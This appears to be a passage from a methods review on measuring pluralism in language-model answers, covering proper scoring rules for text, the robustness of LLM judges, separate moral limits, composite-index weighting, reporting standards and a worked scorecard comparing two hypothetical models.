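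### Proper scoring rules for text

Proper scoring rules can also be applied to text, within limits. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) presents a method for grading students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model first summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct". For each point, it then records whether the instructor and the student each agree, disagree or don't mention it. Finally, a proper rule scores the student's position on each point against the instructor's.

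Suppose a point is true of 20% of the homework. In one version of the rule, answering "true" earns 1 if correct and 0.375 if wrong, answering "false" earns 0.625 if correct and 0 if wrong, and silence earns 0.5. A student who always says "true" averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, and one who always says "false" averages 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Guessing therefore averages the same as silence, and a student needs real knowledge to average more.

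These scores agreed better with students' overall grades than the instructor's marks for the reviews did. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) then adjusted the rewards to fit human marks as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper.

Both methods assume that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common it is. That's reasonable for homework but not for public opinion, where "about 30% of people would say this" is a good answer. Contested questions also have no instructor. A researcher could instead ask the model what share of people would raise each point, and score the answer against comments from people held back for testing. This scoring would be proper, but it would again test forecasting, not whether a reply is balanced or helpful. Its guarantee would hold only if the language model that reads the comments interprets them correctly.

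Evaluators should also test whether any automatic judge of text can be manipulated. Xu and colleagues propose checking that a metric agrees with human ratings, that its score falls when someone deletes half the sentences, and that its score doesn't rise when someone adds filler or hedging. Across seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, language models used as judges agreed best with human ratings but could be manipulated. Metrics based on mutual information, which estimate how much a text reveals about a human-written reference, were harder to manipulate. The same checks would suit a judge of pluralism, since a long, noncommittal reply can easily look balanced.

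### Keeping moral requirements separate

A developer may have good reasons to reject some answers, however popular they are. The clearest way to do so is to test for them separately and publish a list of the unacceptable answers, the reasons for excluding them, and how often the model produces them. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report who set such limits and whether they silence some groups more than others.

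If the distance metric includes a moral penalty, a low score could mean either that the model's answers didn't match public opinion, or that they did and the public holds a view the developer dislikes. Readers couldn't tell which. A separate moral test lets people dispute the moral judgement without disputing the statistics, though the judgement still isn't neutral.

There is a reasonable case for combining everything into one index, since buyers want a simple comparison and an index fixed in advance stops developers from quoting only their best result. Combining several proper scores for the same forecast also does no harm, because their weighted sum is still proper.

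When an index combines different aims, the choice of weights can change which model ranks higher, and nothing about the models determines the right weights. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues refuse to produce a universal score because the weights would be arbitrary and would hide trade-offs. Suppose one model scores 80 for forecasting and 40 for coverage, and another scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, the first model ranks higher, 60 to 57.5. With 40% on forecasting and 60% on coverage, the second ranks higher, 59 to 56.

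An index also allows a good forecast to make up for a dangerous reply. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a minimum for each requirement, then using the measure that matters for the intended use to compare the models that meet every minimum. They still have to judge where to set the minimums.

### What to report

Wu and Bodhwani's minimum reporting standard applies to any study that claims pluralism. It asks for:

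- the aim the study claims to test;
- the group of people used for comparison, and how the researchers sampled them;
- how the researchers collected people's judgements and the answers on offer;
- how they obtained the model's replies or probabilities;
- the metric that tests the claim;
- for subgroups, the number of people and the uncertainty, next to the overall result.

The fourth item includes the prompt, the order of the options, the temperature and the number of replies. *When Synthetic Users Fail* adds the rate of invalid outputs, which can be high. Given the problems with baselines and selective reporting, it would also help to report the scores of simple baselines and a human floor, and the results for every prompt and measure the researchers tried.

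### A scorecard for two models

Suppose a county's population is half rural and half urban. Researchers survey 2,000 people from each group about a new road, and two models, G and H, predict the answers.

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural residents | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Urban residents | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Whole county | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Model G, rural | 90% | 5% | 5% |
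| Model G, urban | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Model H, rural | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Model H, urban | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The researcher also asks each model to write a reply about the road, a topic on which residents hold six distinct views. Under a stated limit, neither model may encourage harassment of campaigners in any of 1,000 test conversations.

| Test | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence for the county, bits | **0** | 0.003 |
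| Log-loss, bits | 1.567 | **1.334** |
| Ranked probability score | 0.423 | **0.383** |
| Log-loss skill against uniform baseline | 1% | **16%** |
| Log-loss skill against marginal baseline | −5% | **10%** |
| Log-loss skill against group lookup | −19% | **−1%** |
| Calibration error | 0.065 | **0.005** |
| Resolution | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total variation for the worst group (about 0.01 by chance) | 0.20 | **0.05** |
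| Lowest ratio of model share to human share | 0.25 | **0.83** |
| Coverage of views | 2 of 6 | **4 of 6** |
| Validity of views | 2 of 3 | **4 of 5** |
| Coverage after the user states an opinion | 1 of 6 | **3 of 6** |
| Breaches of the declared limit (none allowed) | 9 | 3 |

G scores better on Jensen–Shannon divergence alone because its errors about the two groups cancel out exactly. It is the better model for a newspaper that wants only the county's overall split, since H underestimates support by 5 points. But H is more accurate if 70% of those who vote on the road are rural, because G then overestimates support by 8 points while H still underestimates it by 5.

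G's resolution equals H's, so its forecasts distinguish the groups as well as H's do but exaggerate the differences between them. A researcher could probably improve G by moving its group forecasts closer together, using other questions to decide how far. This correction would not make either model ready to talk to the public about the road, because both breached the declared limit.
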